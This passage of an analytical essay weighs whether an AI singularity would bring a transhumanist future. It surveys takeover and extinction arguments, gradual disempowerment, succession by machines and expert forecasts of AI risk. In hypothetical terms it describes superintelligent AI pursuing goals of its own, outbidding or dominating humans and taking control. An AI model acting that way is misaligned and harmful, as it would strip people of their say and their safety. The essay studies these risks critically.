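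The objection that seems hardest to answer is that AI companies can learn in stages. Unlike evolution, they have engineers who can stop the process, look at the results and try again, and each generation of AI systems can help to test and align the next. If every system is only a little more capable than the one that helped to align it, there may never be a moment when everything has to work first time.

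Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there has to be a line between AI systems that could kill everyone and those that could not. A system below the line is safe to test, however it behaves. At some point developers will switch on a system above it, relying on methods that nobody has tried under those conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Kraus accepts that there may be such a line but sees no reason for an abrupt change there. Methods that worked just below it might well work just above it, unless ability jumps sharply at that point.

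The strength of the objection therefore depends on how fast the singularity happens. If ability grows slowly, developers get many small steps and many chances to notice mistakes. In a fast intelligence explosion, each system could be far more capable than the last one tested. Anyone who hopes for an abrupt singularity because it would bring the cures sooner therefore also faces a stronger argument for extinction.

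Kraus also complains that people in the book barely react to the danger. At the start of the story Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet nobody tests it properly and no government has meaningful rules. Real AI has now reached roughly that point in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI in November 2026, reports that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude. But the public was already paying attention. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that in September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of risking human extinction, in a thread that drew more than 170 million views within days. Politicians began to discuss federal oversight. Kraus was right that people would be alarmed, though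 their alarm will protect people only if it leads to effective measures.

The mathematician Klainerman doubts an earlier premise of the argument, that AI can improve itself without continual human help. He argues that present systems work towards objectives that people supply, and that nobody has said what objective would lead a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. If he is right, there may be no intelligence explosion. That is a reason to doubt that any singularity will happen, good or bad, but it doesn't make extinction less likely if one does.

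### War and misuse on the way

People could also destroy themselves before any machine was able to, and the mechanism usually proposed is a race to build AI first. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI because of the risks. They generally agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then build it first. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage next year has a reason to attack this year, even if neither country wants a war.

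Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this point more generally. People react to what they believe is coming, and their reaction can be as disruptive as the event itself, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. Jedlička calls such a rupture a "social singularity", which might happen even if the technological one never did.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist and now a sharp critic of the movement, thinks ordinary people might fight a handover of the world to superintelligent AI. Torres presents this as a description of what might happen, not as a call to arms. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) complains that those who want the handover have not thought about how it would go, and writes that of about 8.3 billion people on Earth, approximately 8.3 billion don't want it. The figure is rhetorical and not based on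 a survey, but the point would stand if a large majority were opposed.

Misuse of advanced AI could let fewer people cause a catastrophe. A machine that could design a pandemic for its own purposes could also design one for a government or a sect. Alignment in the narrow sense, where the AI does what its user wants, makes this danger worse.

A war during an intelligence explosion is one of the things that could follow a singularity, but a war that stopped AI research beforehand would prevent one. Either war might leave survivors who could rebuild and face the same choice again a few centuries later, too late for anyone who had hoped to live to see the outcome.

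### Losing control slowly

Humans could survive in peace and still end up with no say in what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or any AI system plotting to take power.

This argument starts from why societies serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people push for it explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the rest is that economies and states can't run without human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and wages have made up about 60% for over a century, so people provide most of the demand and most of the supply. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas have their own reasons to provide it, and the shopper has money because somebody needs the shopper's work.

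Suppose AI then does nearly every job better and more cheaply. People could lose their influence over society without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human managers loses to one that doesn't. Wages shrink, and so does people's power to strike or boycott. A state that taxes AI profits no longer needs productive citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, because companies can use their new wealth to shift laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

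Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but lose almost all influence over economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and they could eventually die out.

Countries that live on oil give some idea of how a state behaves when it doesn't need its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI companies' output, makes this comparison and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It states that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two are better examples of countries whose citizens are comfortable but have little political power. Norway is also rich in oil and remains a democracy,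 but it was a democracy before it found any. If the comparison holds, the institutions a country has when AI takes over the work could matter a great deal.

Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios hardly react. The feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies have strikes, political parties, bans and revolts. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that the pressures in one area spill over into the others, and that those who resist will lose out to those who don't.

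Both are partly right. A single company or country that holds back does lose ground to its competitors, but none would if they all held back together, so a worldwide agreement could work. Resistance would be most effective early, while workers can still halt an economy by staying at home. But it could also bring on the conflict that Jedlička and Torres expect.

People can have machines do things for them without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they have no realistic way of regaining it. Passengers on an aeroplane, for example, delegate the flying but can still vote for different aviation laws. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling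 AI systems. It also reports three possibilities distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales: AI might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by taking the main part in deciding humanity's future, which could happen even to people who had everything they wanted.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and an AI developer, expects something of that sort. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he predicts an "age of amazing abundance" and also thinks humans will no longer be in control in ten years. This would still be a transhumanist outcome if the abundance included an end to ageing and much better minds, because the definition doesn't require humans to be in charge.

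### Surviving unchanged

Some people would choose to stay as they are, and others might not be allowed to change. A government could let superintelligence run its hospitals and power stations but forbid anyone to alter a human brain or extend life past a certain age. A superintelligence could impose the same rule itself if its makers had told it to preserve humanity and meant humanity as it is now. People might live very well in such a world, but it would disappoint almost every transhumanist.

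A community that refused enhancement while others accepted it would be less secure, because it would depend on the goodwill of far more powerful neighbours. The Amish live much as they please in the United States, but the state protects them with a modern army and chooses to leave them alone.

Musk used a less flattering comparison in an October 2026 interview, which 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) published in Chinese as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He suggested that a superintelligence would treat humans as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. This is close to Chalmers's isolation, and it also shows what is wrong with that outcome, since chimpanzees have no say in the reserve's boundaries.

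*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines whether such an arrangement could last. If bargaining broke down, people would lose nothing only if AI systems could get everything they wanted without touching anything humans have. That condition fails if the systems want even some of the same land, energy or materials. Growth might make the share humans need so small that AI systems wouldn't bother to take it. The paper concedes that this could be right if the systems' goals can be satisfied, but if their goals always call for more, even a tiny share is worth taking.

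Laws and institutions might protect people instead. In the paper's model they are enough only while

d + c > s,

where d is how far the AI systems depend on humans, c is what a conflict would cost the systems, and s is the share of resources that humans need. With invented values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the left side is 0.4 and people are safe. If the machines learn to maintain their own power stations and d falls to zero, the left side is only 0.1 and they are not. The model treats AI systems as bargainers who look only to their own goals. A superintelligence that cared about people would leave them their share whatever the sum came to, so everything comes back to alignment.

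### Enhancement for a few, and competition among many

Even if enhancement works and nobody bans it, it might reach only some people. The biologist Lee Silver imagined in *Remaking Eden* (1997) that parents who could afford to improve their children's genes would start a separate class, whose members, after many generations, could no longer have children with anyone outside it.

Bostrom's reply that new technologies get cheaper is less reassuring in a singularity, because the same delay in access leaves a larger gap when progress is faster. Suppose, for illustration, that each new enhancement reaches most people ten years after it reaches the rich. If the abilities available through the best enhancement double every ten years, the rich are always twice as capable as everyone else. If they double every year, the rich are always 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as capable. Everyone ends up far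 better off than today in both cases, but in the second the rich can always decide what everyone else gets, including whether others receive the next enhancement at all.

Even enhancement for everyone might go wrong. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined uploads that can copy and edit themselves and compete without limits. Uploads that spend time on friendship, music or jokes do less work than those that don't, so if they have to pay for their own computing power, they gradually lose out. Some uploads might go further and replace parts of their own minds with standard modules bought from outside, as a company outsources its accounts, until they no longer had any experiences. The result could be an advanced and very productive civilisation without any conscious beings.

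The economist Robin Hanson described a related world in much more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulated mind, or upload. Because anyone can copy an em, the supply of skilled workers is almost unlimited, and wages fall to about the cost of running one more copy. If it costs a dollar an hour to run a first-rate lawyer, no lawyer can charge much more than a dollar for long. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people and spend most of their waking time at work. Ordinary humans would be retired, and those with investments would live off them.

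Hanson doesn't regard this as a nightmare, because he thinks most ems would find their lives worth living, as most poor people in history did. In Bostrom's scenario, competition goes beyond demanding hard work and removes consciousness, so the outsourced minds would have no experiences to value. Nobody knows whether a mind without experiences could do every job as well as a conscious one.

These worlds matter because they begin with integration. People upload and enhance themselves, as transhumanists hoped, but what they valued later disappears. Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single authority strong enough to restrain competition everywhere. It might be a democratic world government or a tyranny, so the remedy raises the question of who decides again.

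### Would successors count?

In most of these cases, it is fairly clear whether a transhumanist should be pleased. But people sympathetic to the technology disagree about succession, in which machines that are not continuations of existing people replace humanity.

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent robots as the children of human minds, which would inherit the world and go where people could not. The comparison with parents, who don't usually think it a tragedy that their children outlive them, is weaker than it looks, because parents would die anyway and their children don't normally cause their deaths. Moravec also described how a surgeon might transfer a living person's mind to a machine piece by piece, which would let existing people join their descendants, but the future he looked forward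 to did not depend on their doing so.

Musk's remarks show how hard it can be to tell whether somebody holds this view. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he wrote in August 2014 that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Musk later told Axios, in *Elon Musk*, that people must merge with machines to survive the threat from AI, which is the outcome Chalmers calls integration. On 5 October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a recasting of his old warning.

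Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people. Torres quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying. Read literally, the post doesn't go that far, since someone could consider sending superintelligence to the stars a triumph for humanity and still want humans to be there to watch. But months before the post, Mowshowitz had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk was not very concerned about human survival, so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

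In an interview that Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026, however, Musk favoured keeping humans, though two Chinese accounts of it differ in emphasis. 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026), reports that he refused to reduce humans to a bootloader. He argued that nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable, while humans have a long record, so civilisation should keep them as a backup. 虎嗅网 reports that he granted that humans may be only a bootloader but sided with them anyway. In that account, he also recalled that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI might do to people. The backup argument gives a reason to keep humans only until the machines prove reliable, so it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that people matter for their own sake.

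Torres calls the wish for digital successors "pro-extinctionism" and argues that it is common in Silicon Valley, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. Torres also describes "Worthy Successor", a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on AI and the future after humankind. These examples show that some people hold the view and that some of them are well connected, but not how many people hold it.

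Torres applies the label very widely, including to Yudkowsky, who has spent years warning that AI will kill everyone, and to the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander wants scientists to have time to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence, but thinks banning it for ever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". In the future Torres attributes to Alexander, superintelligent AI transforms "those who want to be transformed", which is very different from wiping people out.

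The disagreement comes partly from the word "extinction", which can mean either that everybody dies or that no members of *Homo sapiens* remain. If every living person gradually and willingly became something else, the species would be gone but nobody would have died. Torres argues that an upload would not be the same person, because if a computer can run two copies of someone, they can't both be that person. On this view, a population that uploaded itself would be dead. The argument shows that two copies can't both be the original, but not that a single upload can't be, and Chalmers's case of gradual replacement suggests that it could be. The argument also doesn't apply to people who change while keeping their bodies. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Torres also discusses, wants people to become immortal and very different from what they are now, but says, "I'd rather have my body".

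Many transhumanists would not consider succession, in which everyone now living dies and something more intelligent takes over, a good outcome. Max More regards death as the greatest evil. The FAQ advocates making enhancement widely available, which makes little sense unless there are people to use it. People who sign up for cryonics hope to be revived, and they would not benefit from a future inhabited only by others, however intelligent.

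So whether a singularity implies a transhumanist outcome depends on who has to benefit. On the most generous definition, any flourishing posthuman minds are enough, and the FAQ counts wholly artificial intelligences as posthuman. A singularity that produces superintelligence is then almost a transhumanist outcome by definition, provided the machines flourish, which presumably requires them to be conscious. If living people or their descendants have to benefit, the implication fails if machines take over and people die out, unless "descendants" includes Moravec's mind children. If the people who benefit have to be alive today, it also fails if the cures arrive after they have died.

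People can easily switch between these definitions without noticing. An enthusiast may defend the forecast using the generous definition, which makes it nearly certain to follow, and then draw comfort from it as though it were just as certain under the narrow one. In the table below, only continuations of existing people and their children count, and uploads count as people if they continue someone's life.

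| Outcome | Humans alive? | Humans enhanced? | Humans in control? | Transhumanist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence with other goals kills everyone | No | No | No | No |
| War or misuse on the way | Some or none | No | Any survivors, perhaps | No, though survivors might try again |
| Succession by unrelated machines | No | No | No | Only if the machines count as descendants |
| Absolute disempowerment | Yes, at least for a time | No | No | No |
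| Relative disempowerment, with ordinary lives | Yes | No | No | No |
| A "reserve" for humans | Yes | No | At most inside the fence | No |
| Enhancement banned by human law | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Some people refuse enhancement, others accept | Yes | Those who accept | Perhaps, mainly the enhanced | Yes, for those who accept |
| Enhancement for a few | Yes | A few | The same few | Only for the few |
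| Unlimited competition among uploads | Yes at first, later unclear | Yes | No | At first, but perhaps not for long |
| Benevolent superintelligence rules and shares its cures | Yes | Those who want it | No | Yes |
| Integration open to everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes, as enhanced people | Yes |

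## What odds do forecasters give to good and bad outcomes?

Several groups have asked experts to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes from advanced AI. The questions usually refer to AI that outperforms people at everything, or to very rapid progress in AI, rather than to a singularity by name. They also classify outcomes by how good or bad they would be for humanity, not by whether anyone would live longer.

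### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest of the surveys described here. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presented the results in a journal in October 2025, two years after the survey.

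Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. This means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers of the 2,704 people who did so:

| Long-run impact on humanity | Median | Mean |
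|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for instance if people flourish far more than now | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for instance if humanity dies out | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to 75% because the middle respondent differs from row to row. The means add up to 100%, with 52% for good outcomes of either kind and 27% for bad ones.

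Grace and colleagues also report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. This is the share of people whose two "good" figures added up to more than their two "bad" ones, not a 68% chance that things will go well. It would include someone who gave 35% to good outcomes, 30% to bad ones and the rest to neutral. Nearly half of these optimists (48%) gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists (59%) gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

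The respondents thought machines that outperform human workers might lead to a singularity, but such machines are not yet one. In answer to separate questions, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The median chances of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress, such as a tenfold increase, were 20% and 80% over the same periods. So when respondents rated how good or bad the outcome would be, most were probably rating a change that takes decades. No question covered how good or bad an abrupt intelligence explosion would be, and the answers might have been quite different.

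Researchers were more hopeful in earlier surveys. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in the 2016 round to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three rounds, though the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. A separate survey of 524 researchers in 2019 had medians of 20% for extremely good and 2% for extremely bad. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon" (Grace's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*).

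AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the table records what researchers thought before they had seen most of that progress.

### Superforecasters against experts

AI researchers know about AI but have no special skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore held a tournament from June to October 2022 that included both subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

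The groups disagreed most about AI. Grace and colleagues report the tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

The Forecasting Research Institute paid participants to persuade each other, and they argued for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a smaller project, a structured discussion among 22 people who disagreed about AI. A "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If the two groups were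 the same size, averaging their figures would give about 10%, which is far from both groups' forecasts.

The tournament has not yet given a reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse. By 2025, events had settled 38 of its 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and experts had given 8.6%. Both groups were also much too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. More importantly, how accurate a person had been so far showed almost no correlation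 with how much long-term risk that person expected.

### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of its questions are conditional on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by then, while in the "rapid" one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The rapid scenario is probably the closest to a singularity of all the conditions in these surveys.

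In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| AI catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

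A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, would still leave over seven billion alive, so these are not odds of extinction. They do support the point that a faster singularity is more dangerous. Panellists on both sides thought rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt.

Small differences in the threshold can change such figures a lot. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance at one in five that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. This is consistent with LEAP's 1% for an event that kills 800 million people, because the survey's outcome includes much smaller events and weapons capabilities that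 are never used.

*Introducing LEAP* stated in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. A reader objected that the institute had misreported its own question. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched 2030, which is different from the probability of that scenario. If they were all certain that 2030 would be a borderline case, with 23% of panellists calling it rapid, they would all answer 23% despite having no doubt about the outcome. Multiplying 23% by the 10% in the table would therefore not give an overall chance of catastrophe.

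The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 42% of the public. Panellists also compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. On average, experts gave an 11% chance, and superforecasters an 8.5% chance, to the top level of the scale, an impact on a par with the rise of humans. A change that big would surely count as a singularity, but the scale measures only the size of the impact, which could be harmful, as the rise of humans was for many other species.

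### Wording and who answers

Wording affects even trained researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

| Probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| from future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| from human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
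| from future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The outcome in the second question is one way the outcome in the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet respondents gave it higher figures. Different people answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers rather than any one person's. The means are also well above the 9% that respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes, even though that question told them to assume that the powerful machines would exist, which if anything should have raised the figure. Perhaps people who have to divide 100% among five options leave less for the last one.

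FRI found a much larger effect when it questioned members of the public. It gave some of them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. A factor of a million would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

Grace doubts that her respondents made this kind of mistake. Someone who means a ten-thousandth of a percent, but feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't. If the numbers came from confusion, more thought should have lowered them. Both replies are good, but asking AI researchers the "1 in X" version of the question would be better.

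The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the first question in the table. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' median. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arose because people who attend an event on AI risk tend to be worried about it already.

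*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance. Epoch AI describes the 2025 group as, roughly, junior AI professionals who expect high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Their median forecasts of how AI would do in 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly right, but the tournament showed that accuracy about the next year is little evidence of accuracy about 2100.

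Experts invited to FRI's tournament may have leaned the same way. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

Critics have raised a similar doubt about AI Impacts, which has received money from funders connected with the movement. Only 15% of the researchers it contacted took part in its survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that such surveys attract junior people and those "who are keen to have their voices heard" (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

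Worried people may have been keener to take part in the survey, but that can't explain the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. Senior researchers were only somewhat less likely to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. 56% of those with over 10,000 citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field did so, compared with 58% of all respondents.

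Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the first of the three extinction questions in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their answers should not be counted as 241 additional forecasts. The comparison is more useful for showing how widely the researchers disagreed, which is not apparent from their median of 5%.

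### Extinction by what means?

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. He said it was also unclear what the imagined AI could do and when it would exist. He thinks this vagueness distracts from harms AI is already causing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would ever exist, and he doubts that most respondents analyse the risks carefully.

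Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that the subject deserves "at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of others. She has since added that people often used to claim that nobody working on AI was worried about extinction. The survey disproved that, whether or not the worry is justified. She agrees that the figures are rough guesses, but argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess.

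Van Erven's criticism is strong against anyone who treats 5% as a measurement of the risk. An insurer can use records of past fires to estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing how any of the fires will start. There are no such records for extinction caused by AI, so an estimate has to rest on some idea of how it could happen, and a respondent with no such idea is guessing. Grace's reply is enough if the 5% only measures opinion.

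However, naming a mechanism might not have lowered the estimates. The only version of the question that named one, loss of control, had the highest median of the three. The objection also applies to the estimates for good outcomes, since the survey didn't specify how AI would bring about "rapid growth in human flourishing". A transhumanist who dismisses the 5% for extremely bad outcomes as baseless therefore can't rely on the 10% for extremely good ones.

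### "Extremely good" is not the same as "transhumanist"

A researcher who expects AI to end poverty, dull work and most cancers, while people still die at about ninety, could reasonably call that outcome extremely good, though it would not be transhumanist. Another might expect ageing to end and consider that bad, because of overcrowding or tyrants who never die. So two people could give the same answer to the AI Impacts question and expect opposite things about ageing.

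The category for bad outcomes has the same problem. A respondent who thinks that losing control is terrible in itself could count a benevolent superintelligence that takes charge of the world and cures everyone as "permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and she suspects that the share is low.

The researchers gave "extremely good" outcomes a mean probability of 23%. If every transhumanist outcome counts as extremely good, their mean probability for a transhumanist outcome is at most 23%, and it is lower if some extremely good futures are not transhumanist. This ceiling is rough, because some respondents may have counted longer lives as only more good than bad.

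In a survey in June and July 2026, LEAP panellists forecast life expectancy in the United States, which is now 79. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Some panellists thought the gains would go mainly to people with higher incomes.

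American life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. The experts forecast a rise of 16 years over the next 77, assuming AI can match the best human scientists by 2030. That would be a welcome gain, but it is far less than transhumanists hope for. Amodei thinks today's children may be able to live as long as they want.

The figures are for period life expectancy, which is how long newborns would live on average if the death rate at every age stayed as it was in that year. If everyone stopped ageing and kept a young adult's risk of dying, roughly one in a thousand each year, life expectancy would be about 1,000 years. So the median expert evidently doesn't think it likely that most Americans will have stopped ageing by 2100, even after rapid progress in AI.

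A median forecast of 95 is still compatible with a substantial chance of an end to ageing, though not with confidence in one. Suppose that an expert gives 30% to an end to ageing and 70% to ordinary medical progress. The expert's median, the value as likely to be too high as too low, would still be in the nineties, because it falls within the range expected from ordinary progress.

Longer lives might not make people much more satisfied, either. The same panellists expected average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only slightly by 2040, from 5.44 now to about 5.5 or 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, however fast AI advanced.

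A transhumanist outcome requires both longer lives and greater abilities. These forecasts bear only on longer lives, because none of them covers enhanced minds or uploading.

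## Does the charge of wishful thinking refute the forecasts?

Critics of transhumanism often focus more on why people believe its forecasts than on whether the forecasts are right. They usually blame wishful thinking, believing something, or believing it more strongly, because one wants it to be true. In their view, people are afraid to die, so they persuade themselves that a machine will soon save them. But the critics disagree about what the wish is and who has it, and some versions of the charge are much more damaging than others.

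### Escapism

The science journalist John Horgan made the best-known version of the charge in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. Integral Options' *IEEE Spectrum* (2008) reprints the opening, in which Horgan, aged 54 and with a bad knee, says he "would love to believe" that the singularity is near. But he concluded, in a passage that Andrew Sullivan's blog quoted at the time, that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He credited the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod with the phrase "the rapture for nerds", which refers to some Christians' belief that Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Horgan found the longing understandable, but he wanted scientists and engineers to work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead of "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

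Calling transhumanism "escapist" is mainly a complaint about how people spend their time. Someone could accept every transhumanist forecast and still think engineers should work on malaria instead. The charge that it is "pseudoscientific" does concern the forecasts, but critics need separate evidence to support it.

In *Singularity Schtick*, a later column in Scientific American, Horgan wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own predictions or just used them to sell books, lectures and food supplements. That is a different accusation, because someone who doubts his own predictions isn't thinking wishfully. But the difference matters little to a listener, since both accusations imply that Kurzweil would make the predictions whatever the evidence was.

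Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, stood by his 2008 article but no longer found believers funny. Some of the world's richest men had taken up versions of the idea, and ChatGPT had caught him by surprise. His surprise counts slightly in favour of the believers, who had expected faster progress in AI than he had.

### A secular faith

Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, argues that transhumanism turns traditional religious hopes into secular ones and credits technology with the power to save people. She says religion and transhumanism both pursue perfection, wish to end poverty and sickness, believe the future must be better than the past, and are preoccupied with transcendence. The main difference is that believers rely on prayer, ritual and moral discipline, while transhumanists rely on machines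 and medicine.

She finds the religious themes mostly in transhumanists' expectation of immortality inside computers, but calls their project of enhancing people in the present straightforwardly secular.

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, has made a related case about Kurzweil and other advocates of AI. Tirosh-Samuelson quotes his view that their movement "never strays far from the apocalyptic traditions of Western culture". Geraci also compared American and Japanese robotics. Shinto priests consecrated some early Japanese robots. Japanese engineers liked to give their robots human bodies, whereas he found that Americans wanted to escape the body altogether. If he is right, engineers' hopes depend on the religion around them as well as on what they know about machines.

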